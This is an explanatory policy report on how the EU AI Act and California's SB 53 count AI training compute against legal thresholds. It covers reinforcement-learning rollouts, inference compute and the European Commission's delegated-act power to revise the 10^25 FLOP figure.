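# How laws let regulators revise the rules for counting AI training compute

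## What a compute-counting rule contains and which parts can be revised

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union and California both use it to decide which models are subject to the heaviest legal duties. Once the total passes a threshold set in law, the developer takes on obligations that developers of smaller models do not have, such as reporting serious incidents.

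A law that sets a compute threshold also needs to establish what counts as training and how a developer should calculate the total. Together these make up a counting rule. Lawmakers write the rule with current training methods in mind, so it may fit badly once developers change their methods. Whether anyone can revise it, and how quickly, depends on the powers of revision in the law.

The two main rules are in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Under the current text of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to the class "with systemic risk", and the provider may try to rebut that presumption. In SB 53 (reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *California SB 53*, 2025), training with more than 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so there is no presumption for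 the developer to rebut.

California's compute threshold is ten times the European one. Both laws cover only models with a wide range of uses, so neither applies to a model that can only play chess, however much compute was used to train it.

### How training adds up to a number

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. In these laws, a FLOP figure is always the total number of operations, not the speed at which they are performed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip performs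 about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 chips, and more in practice, because chips rarely sustain their peak speed.

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them in stages:

- In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better.
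- In fine-tuning, the adjustment continues on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers of its own, called rollouts. A person, an automatic check or a separate reward model scores them, and the software shifts the parameters towards the kind of answer that scored well.

Developers often repeat or interleave the later stages. They may also have a model write some of the training text, called synthetic data.

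For many language models a short formula gives the approximate total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training. The 6 comes from the way each token passes through the model. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

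6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used to process every token, and assumes that the model is large relative to the length of text it handles at once. Other designs need a more detailed count.

### Why legislators chose compute

Ideally, a law about dangerous capabilities would measure those capabilities, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and good tests are slow and disputed. Compute is more practical because a developer knows it early. The EU legislators reasoned in the Act's *Recital 112* (Mishcon de Reya's edition) that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's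 Joint Research Centre with the same main title as the 2024 paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that providers can be sufficiently certain roughly one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins.

Training compute is also easy to calculate from the model's design or from records of hardware use. Outsiders can check it to some extent. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can see how much computing a customer bought without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts most small firms and university groups. On Heim and Koessler's assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing and one of 10^26 about $70 million. Those figures are based on a rental price they thought rather optimistic, and they exclude staff and all computing beyond pre-training.

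Counting compute matters only if compute is connected with what models can do. The case for that connection rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger runs achieved lower error. Models with smaller prediction errors also tend to perform better on useful tasks, though the link is much weaker for any single task than for an average over many.

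Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. They conclude that a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" to select models for closer examination, and that the safeguards a model needs should be decided through that examination. In its guidelines, the Commission also calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but keeps it as the most suitable measure at present.

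CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers get more out of fine-tuning, small specialised models and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Defenders of using compute as a filter now partly agree. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. A year later Heim and three co-authors wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which found that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened and added that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Heim and his co-authors still preferred compute to the alternatives. But if expert advice on counting becomes outdated that fast, a legislature is unlikely to write a rule that never needs revising.

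### Threshold, scope and method

A counting rule has three parts, and they can go out of date separately.

The threshold, the number of operations above which duties or a presumption arise, is the most visible part of the rule, and it is not obvious whether it should be raised or lowered. More efficient training methods let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But regulators can examine only so many models, and society may learn to cope with capabilities that once looked dangerous; both are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they thought the lower figure would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their recommendation assumes that the threshold should pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models. Someone who wanted it to catch every model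 above a fixed level of capability would have to argue for lowering it over time.

The scope of the count is the set of activities whose operations go into the total. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act covers all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so the same model may well have different totals in the two jurisdictions.

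In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that developers repeat it so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden for little gain in accuracy. The growth of reinforcement learning has since weakened the first reason.

The estimation method is the formula or measurement that produces the figure, together with the error that the regulator will tolerate. Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works across different kinds of model and training. In its guidelines the Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, and describes two. One works from the model's architecture, as in the formula above. The other works from the hardware:

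C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the average share of that speed they achieve.

A hypothetical model shows how much each part of the rule can matter. Suppose the model has 250 billion parameters and its developer pre-trains it on 6 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 0.5 × 10^24, and generating synthetic data for private use adds another 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Each row of the table after the first changes one part of the rule and keeps the model the same.

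| Rule | Threshold | Scope of the count | Estimation method | Total | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10^25 | All the activities above | Architecture | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| New threshold | 2 × 10^25 | All the activities above | Architecture | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| New scope | 10^25 | Synthetic data left out | Architecture | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| New method | 10^25 | All the activities above | Hardware | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |

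The last row assumes 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 2.8 million seconds (about 32 days) at an average of 35% of that speed. If the developer had put the average at 40%, the same formula would have given 1.12 × 10^25 and the model would have stayed covered. Changes to the rule can also bring a model under the law. If the law had at first excluded synthetic data, adding it to the count would have made this developer subject to the duties, even though the developer had done nothing differently.

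The practical importance of the counting method is debatable. Heim and Koessler thought the details were not critical because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth, and a developer at the frontier will soon pass the threshold whichever formula it uses. This seems right for the largest developers, but it applies less well to a firm whose model is close to the threshold or one that plans its training to stay just below it.

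The choice of unit can also matter. California counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU counts only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler noted that training mostly uses floating-point arithmetic at present but that this could change. On a plain reading of the two rules, a developer that moved part of its training to integer arithmetic would lower its EU total but not its California total.

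### Who can revise each part

Four kinds of power are available for changing a counting rule, and they differ in who acts and in whether the result binds anyone.

The legislature can change any part of the rule by amending the law. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, on the legal news site Mondaq, the regulation postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models. The regulation also left the 10^25 figure unchanged.

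An agency can amend the law where the legislature has delegated that power to it, but only within the limits of the delegation. Its amendments bind developers as the original text did. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold through delegated acts, which are binding measures that the European Parliament or the Council can veto.

An agency can issue guidance on how it reads the law and means to enforce it. The main example for compute is the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which contain much of the detail on scope and method. Under them, for instance, a provider who generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten should count the operations for all 100, but need not count the compute used to train a separate reward model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission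 bases its enforcement on them and can amend or withdraw them itself.

Finally, a law may let an agency only recommend changes. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The definition stays the same until the legislature acts.

The power needed to revise a part of the rule therefore depends on where lawmakers put that part. In the EU, the threshold is in an article of the Act, the outline of the scope is in a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble), and the estimation method is in guidelines. California put both the threshold and the scope in the statute but prescribed no estimation method, so developers there have to choose their own.

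## How reinforcement learning changes what the count measures

When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, developers used nearly all of a language model's training compute for pre-training, so a count of pre-training alone came close to the total. Since then, reinforcement learning has taken a growing share. It also involves kinds of computation that the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D leaves out, and neither the EU's rule nor California's makes clear how much reinforcement learning compute a developer should count.

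### The arithmetic of one step

A reinforcement-learning step begins with a batch of prompts, for example mathematics problems. The model writes several rollouts for each one. Writing a token takes one forward pass through the network, or about 2P operations, where P is the number of parameters. (Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. For these, P means the active parameters.)

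Developers then score the rollout. If the problem has a known answer, a small program can check the rollout with very little arithmetic. A legal memo has no answer key, so developers use a reward model or a general language model acting as a judge. The judge must at least process the rollout, which takes about two operations per token for each of the judge's parameters.

The training software then updates the model by running the chosen rollouts through the network again and calculating how to change each parameter. This takes the usual number of operations, about 6P per token. The developer may drop the other rollouts. For instance, if every answer to a prompt gets the same score, many methods can't use a comparison of those answers to improve the model.

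A rollout that the developer trains on therefore costs about 8P operations per token, and one that the developer throws away costs about 2P. If the model generates T tokens in total and the developer trains on a fraction f of them, the compute for reinforcement learning, leaving the scoring aside, is roughly

C ≈ P × T × (2 + 6f)

A developer who applies 6PD to pre-training tokens alone leaves out all of this compute. Adding the tokens used for updates to D counts the 6f but still omits the 2 for generation. Generation's share of the compute rises as the developer trains on a smaller fraction of its rollouts, from 25% if it trains on all of them to 57% for a quarter and 77% for a tenth.

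The European Commission guidelines also give a more general formula, which multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a "full pass" (one forward and one backward pass). This does not fit generation either, because generation has no backward pass. Applying the formula literally would count 6P operations for each generated token instead of 2P. The formula was clearly made for pre-training, and providers may choose another method, so they can avoid this overcount.

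In reinforcement learning, generating training examples can take far more compute than updating the model on them. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself and searched through many continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and training on that move took about 10^11, so generation took several hundred times as much compute as training. Language models do not usually search like this, but reinforcement learning allows it.

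### How large a share it takes

The older rule of thumb, that fine-tuning takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, held up reasonably well for large language models until late 2024. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 405B used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations for fine-tuning on examples, against 3.8 × 10^25 for pre-training. There were exceptions even then, such as Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training, according to Heim and Koessler.

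Reasoning models, which are language models trained largely through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, broke the pattern. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, made them well known. Most developers disclose little about the training. Much of what is public appears in *How far can reasoning models scale*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI.

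Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with benchmark scores close to o1's, took about 6 × 10^23 operations and generated some 2 trillion tokens. That is about 20% of the compute used to pre-train the base model. Erben and colleagues describe the same estimate as 20% of R1's whole budget, but the underlying numbers put it nearer 17%. Reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

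I would not read the two low figures as evidence that reinforcement learning is cheap at the frontier.

Before the reinforcement learning, both developers had fine-tuned their models on chains of reasoning generated by other developers' reasoning models (R1 for Nvidia, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft), so their models benefited from reinforcement learning that other developers had done.

OpenAI has said only that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI takes this figure to refer to compute for reasoning training. It estimated that, at that pace, reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year, after which its growth would slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year.

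The shift could also lower a model's total training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until recently, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers everything after it. The new techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old approach needs $20 million and $2 million under the new one. Post-training rises from 1% of total spending to 9%, although the amount spent on it stays the same.

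These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. If they are roughly right, a threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had lacked the time and data to apply the new methods to a larger model, and that its next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

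There seem to be no public estimates of reinforcement learning's share of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. The newest detailed figures come from a much smaller project, the Thomson models, which Thomson Reuters built by training existing models further. Reinforcement learning took about 44% of the compute Thomson Reuters used to train the larger one. That figure excludes the original training of the model it started from, so it is not comparable with R1's 20%.

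### What the legal texts include

Neither law mentions rollouts, and nor does the Commission's annex on counting. A developer has to reason from more general words.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities, but its three examples (pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning) do not include reinforcement learning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning likely counts. Reinforcement learning should count too, either as a form of fine-tuning or because the words "such as" leave the list open. The recital is less clear about which steps within reinforcement learning count. A developer could argue that only the updates to the model enhance it, and that generating outputs merely prepares for those updates.

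The Commission's guidelines make it difficult to argue that only parameter updates count, because they define training compute in two ways. For models outside the systemic-risk class, it is the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative amount, and providers should generally include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The second definition would have little point if it covered only updates.

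The rule on private synthetic data, which covers discarded samples, supports the same conclusion. Rollouts are also text that a model generates and then learns from, and dropping the worst of them is the same kind of selection. The better reading is therefore that the compute used to generate rollouts counts, including rollouts that are discarded.

The same annex complicates this by letting providers leave out failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results they discard. Suppose a developer abandons a week of reinforcement learning because the scoring was faulty, and restarts from the earlier version of the model. The rollouts from that week look like a failed experiment. But if the developer keeps the partly trained model and changes only the scoring, the week's work has contributed to the final model. Many real cases will fall between these two.

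Erben and colleagues reach a similar result. They would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts from the model in training meet the second criterion, as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself did. The study is advice from outside experts and does not state the Commission's position.

Reward models are harder to classify because the guidelines exclude the compute for training one but do not address the compute for running it. The general rule favors counting it, since the scores determine what the model in training learns. The guidelines also exclude evaluations, but only "purely diagnostic" ones that do not improve the model, so a provider probably could not exclude scoring by calling it evaluation. Erben and colleagues would count the running of a frozen preference model when its output depends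 on the model in training, but not ratings of stored answers that other developers could reuse. Counting is also difficult in practice when the scoring model belongs to another company and is accessed over the internet, because the developer may have no way of knowing its size or the hardware it runs on.

The exclusions also affect models that learn from another model's answers. A provider does not count the compute used to train the parent model, including its reinforcement learning. It must count the compute used to generate the answers unless they are publicly accessible. One compute-intensive course of reinforcement learning can thus improve many later models while adding very little to their totals.

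SB 53 is more explicit that reinforcement learning counts, since it names both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the stages whose computing goes into the total. Executive Order 14110, a US order since revoked, had left this unclear even for fine-tuning. But SB 53 does not break reinforcement learning into its parts. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers generating the outputs the model learns from, and probably running a judge. It could even cover training a reward model, because California has no counterpart to the EU's list of exclusions.

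### A model close to the threshold

The following hypothetical model shows what these readings amount to. It has 10^11 active parameters, and its developer pre-trains it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer then generates 128 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each for 2 million prompts, a total of 5.12 × 10^12 tokens. It trains on a quarter of the rollouts and discards the rest.

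| What the developer counts | FLOP added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Updates on a quarter of the rollouts | 0.77 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating that quarter | 0.26 × 10^24 | 1.002 × 10^25 |
| Generating the discarded rollouts | 0.77 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Running a judge of the same size over every rollout | 1.02 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |

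The model stays under the EU threshold of 10^25 if the developer counts only the updates, but is about 8% over if the developer also counts the generation of all rollouts. These proportions are plausible because updates and generation together come to about 20% of pre-training, which is Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

The guidelines accept an error of 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, that is 2.9 × 10^24, almost three times all the compute used for generation. Whether generation counts still matters, because the margin exists for providers that may struggle to obtain precise estimates. A provider that knows how many tokens its model generated has no such difficulty, so leaving generation out is a decision about scope. The guidelines also ask providers to document their assumptions, so the omission should at least be visible on paper. From the outside, a regulator would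 still find it hard to tell an omission of this size from ordinary error.

The proposal by Erben and colleagues has a related problem. Their first rule counts the rollouts, but they also propose that developers need not track in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. In the example, generating the rollouts is about 9% of the total, so a developer could leave it untracked and remain below the threshold, unless the regulator asked for it.

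The margin will not always cover the difference. With about 3.4 times as many rollouts, generation in this example would exceed 30% of a total that included only pre-training and updates. This model would by then be over 10^25 on either reading, but one with less pre-training might not be. In 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a 3.4-fold increase would take a little over two months, though Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year.

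Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The developer in the example finishes pre-training below it and can then extend the reinforcement learning for as long as the results justify the cost. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will meet the threshold, so the duty might arise partway through this stage. California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, so the developer's plans for reinforcement learning matter from the start.

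### How the Thomson developers counted

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare published example of a developer applying the EU method to reinforcement learning. It uses the hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U, for each stage of training and adds up the results. The total for the larger model was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Further pre-training accounted for 54% of this, the main reinforcement-learning chips for 39%, and a stage of learning from pairs of better and worse answers for about 1%.

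The remaining 6% or so came from judges, which are language models that scored the answers. The team set aside 32 chips to run them in each of two reinforcement-learning stages, and counted those chips for the full length of the stage. For the smaller model in the family, the judges' share was about 10%. So at least one developer has counted the compute used to run reward models, although the guidelines leave open whether to include it. This company's practice doesn't bind others, but it shows that the count is feasible when the judges run on the developer's own hardware.

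The hardware method has an advantage here because it counts everything the chips do, including discarded rollouts, without anyone having to identify them. Its weak point is U, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. During further pre-training of the smaller model, Chen and colleagues measured 85%, with very little variation. They measured 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, in the first reinforcement-learning stage and 56%, plus or minus 19.3, in the second. Relative to the average for each stage, that spread is wider than the Commission's 30%. It moves the overall total by only about 16%, because further pre-training makes up so much of the total. The total would be less certain for a model with a larger share of reinforcement learning.

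The assumptions about U matter even more than the spread. Chen and colleagues report that their total is about 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30% throughout. Their 85% is well above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as typical for language models, so the total may be too high.

Mixed number formats also make the count harder. Nvidia generated rollouts for Llama-Nemotron Ultra in an 8-bit format and made the updates in a 16-bit one, and its chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit. The guidelines count every operation equally whatever the format, but the developer has to choose the right peak speed for each part of the work. Epoch AI used the 16-bit speed for the whole stage and got about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. The 8-bit speed would have given twice as many. Erben and colleagues add that when training and generation share a chip, its usage figures do not separate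 the two.

The Thomson total leaves out the original training of Qwen3.5-397B, the open-weight model the team started from, whose parameters anyone can download. Under the guidelines, a provider that builds on existing weights should include the compute used to train them. (Companies that modify someone else's model also face a separate compute test, for which a count of their own stages may be the right one.) Chen and colleagues conclude that their model is far below 10^25. The published total of 4.6 × 10^23 does not establish this, but the conclusion is probably correct. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so by the 6PD formula it would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 by itself, and the largest dataset in the Commission's examples has 36 trillion.

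### Compute spent answering users

Neither count includes the operations a model performs to answer users after its release. Recital 111 covers computing only up to deployment, and SB 53 counts the computing used to train. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU rule with the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model.

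A developer can make a model more capable at inference, without training it further, by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and selecting the best. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference through inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but there is little dispute that more inference can reduce the training needed.

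Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, analyzed OpenAI's benchmark data for its reasoning models. He finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Such increases in training were feasible while developers were starting from very little, but he expects them to become impractical soon. Most further gains from this approach would then depend on longer reasoning when the model is used. The data come from a single company, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. If it does, reinforcement learning's share of the training count may level off while more of a model's capability comes from compute that isn't counted toward the thresholds.

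Purpose determines whether compute counts, since a model does the same arithmetic when it writes a rollout as when it answers a customer. If a developer later trains on those customer answers, they arguably become private synthetic data, and the compute used to generate them might belong in the next model's total. The guidelines do not cover this case.

Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem. Suppose the model in the worked example wrote 100 million answers a day, each 2,000 tokens long. In 26 days it would use as much compute as it took to generate all the rollouts. Serving twice as many customers would double its inference compute without improving its answers. The compute spent on each task is more relevant, but customers can often adjust it, and it has no fixed value when the developer has to decide whether the law applies.

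## Changing the EU threshold by delegated act

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can change the figure of 10^25 by delegated act unless the European Parliament or the Council (the governments of the member states) objects. No delegated act had changed the figure by late July 2026, although France, Germany and at least part of the industry wanted it raised, and the Joint Research Centre study supported raising it.

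### What Article 51(3) requires

In the version on the European Commission's website, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds in the first two paragraphs of the article and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, in response to technological changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It must do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art.

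The two examples support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford a training run above 10^25 operations, and the threshold has to rise if it is to cover only the leading models. Article 51(3) does not specify which consideration should prevail.

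Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model that met it in 2024 may fall well short of the leading models in 2026. Under this definition, the threshold should follow the leading models, which in most years means raising it.

The reference to "thresholds" in the first paragraph of Article 51 is odd because that paragraph contains no number. It places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The word probably refers to cut-off scores that the Commission might set when it evaluates capabilities. If it referred to the capability test itself, the Commission could redefine the whole class, and that reading is hard to defend under the EU treaty.

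Lawyers can also disagree about how far Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to act. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a 2025 analysis from the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls the provision a "statutory duty". The wording supports this reading, since "shall adopt" expresses an obligation, whereas Article 52(4), on the criteria for designating individual models, only empowers the Commission to act.

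But the duty depends on a condition, and the Commission judges whether that condition is met. The duty also has no deadline. When a law doesn't specify timing, the Commission may decide when to adopt such measures, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By contrast, the July 2026 amendments require the Commission to adopt a different set of delegated acts, on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety law, by August 2, 2027, as Mondaq reports.

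On the most plausible reading, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold if it accepts that the number is out of date, but gives it wide discretion in deciding whether it is.

The Commission's own statements have slightly narrowed its room to leave the threshold unchanged. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Out-Law that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. He added that the threshold should change over time, which came close to accepting that 10^25 no longer fits. But the number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek's results are a reason to lower it, so the Commission could still maintain that no particular change had become necessary.

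### Who could make the Commission act

The main legal remedy for inaction is Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). A member state, the Parliament or the Council can call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to bring the case before the EU courts.

Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015. An EU law on biocides, the chemicals used in products such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 13, 2013, setting scientific criteria for substances that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline. In *Sweden v Commission*, the EU's General Court held that the Commission had failed to meet a clear and precise obligation. The Commission adopted the criteria for biocides in September 2017, almost two years after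 the judgment.

A case about the compute threshold would be harder to win than Sweden's, which relied on a missed deadline. A complainant under Article 51(3) would have to persuade the court that a change had become necessary and that the Commission could not reasonably think otherwise. The court would probably give the Commission a lot of latitude on such a technical forecast. Even a successful complainant would get only a declaration that the Commission had failed to act, and the Commission would still choose the number.

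Companies and campaign groups, by contrast, can generally bring such a case only over a measure that the Commission should have addressed to them or that would have affected them directly and individually. A threshold applies to everyone who trains a large enough model, so a developer whose model is just above 10^25 could not easily sue for a higher threshold.

The remaining options are mostly forms of political pressure. Members of the Parliament can question the Commission and pass resolutions. National governments can raise the matter on the European AI Board, where their representatives advise the Commission. The Parliament or the Council could also revoke the Commission's power, but then only an amendment to the Act could change the threshold.

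### From draft to binding rule

Article 290 TFEU allows the legislature to let the Commission supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of a law. The law has to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power explicitly. Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions for all the Act's delegated powers, including the one over the threshold. Three of its paragraphs now have new wording from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. A change to the threshold would go through these steps:

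1. **Consultation of national experts.** The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts named by each member state. It has to listen to them but does not need their approval. Under a 2016 agreement on law-making between the three institutions, the Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time, and their experts can attend the meetings.
2. **Public feedback.** The Commission normally publishes the draft online for four weeks so that anyone can comment. This practice comes from the 2016 agreement and the Commission's working rules, as Article 97 itself requires only the consultation of national experts.
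3. **Adoption.** The Commission adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council simultaneously. The act is now final in content but not yet in force.
4. **Objection period.** The Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either of them can extend the period by another three months, and an objection from either is enough to stop the act.
5. **Entry into force.** If neither objects, the act can take effect, and the new number replaces the old one in Article 51. The wait can be shorter if both institutions tell the Commission early that they will not object.

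The Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but cannot amend it. If the Commission proposed 10^26 and the Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25, the Parliament would have to reject the act and hope for a better one. The treaty also makes rejection difficult. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 out of 720, so abstentions and absences in effect help the act to pass. The Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of both the number of states and their populations. The Commission is therefore in a strong position once it has decided on a new threshold.

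The legislature chooses the length of the objection period. In the same amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union set a period of two months, extendable by two more, for a delegated power in the EU's Machinery Regulation.

The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used its delegated powers at least nine months before the term ends, by about November 1, 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends, by about May 1, 2029.

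The European Parliament or the Council can at any time revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date given in the decision. It does not affect delegated acts already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and the Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until the legislature amended the AI Act.

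### What the power reaches

The Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, since Article 51(3) expressly names the thresholds, but this power probably has limits. A threshold of 10^30 would leave the compute presumption with no models to apply to, and one of 10^22 would extend it to a great many ordinary models. Either would undo the legislature's decision to have a special class for the most capable models. Nobody is proposing either change, and a move to 10^26 would not raise this problem.

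The power to supplement benchmarks and indicators is less familiar but could be more useful. Under Article 51(1), a model can qualify as a systemic-risk model if evaluations show it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. The Commission could adopt a delegated act that lists tests for these capabilities and sets a qualifying score for each.

The main difficulty is finding benchmarks that stay useful over time. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission from mid-2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that relying fully on benchmarks would not yet give companies enough legal certainty. Models soon reach the top scores, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and there is no standard way of running them. If the Commission wrote a particular benchmark into the law, it might have to revise it more often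 than the compute threshold.

It is much less clear whether the Commission could change what the number measures. Article 51(2) refers to the computation used for a model's "training". As developers get more capability from inference, the Commission might want to count the computation used for inference as well. The treaty reserves the "essential elements" of an area to the legislature. In a 2012 case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice explained that these include rules requiring political choices that only the legislature should make.

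Three arguments favor a broad power. First, a threshold means nothing without a rule on what to count, so a power to update it would be of little use if developers could move the relevant computing outside the count. Second, the legislature described the scope of the count only in Recital 111, which suggests that it saw the details as technical. Third, compute only triggers a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The political choice was to put heavier duties on models with those capabilities, and changing how the Commission identifies them would not alter that choice.

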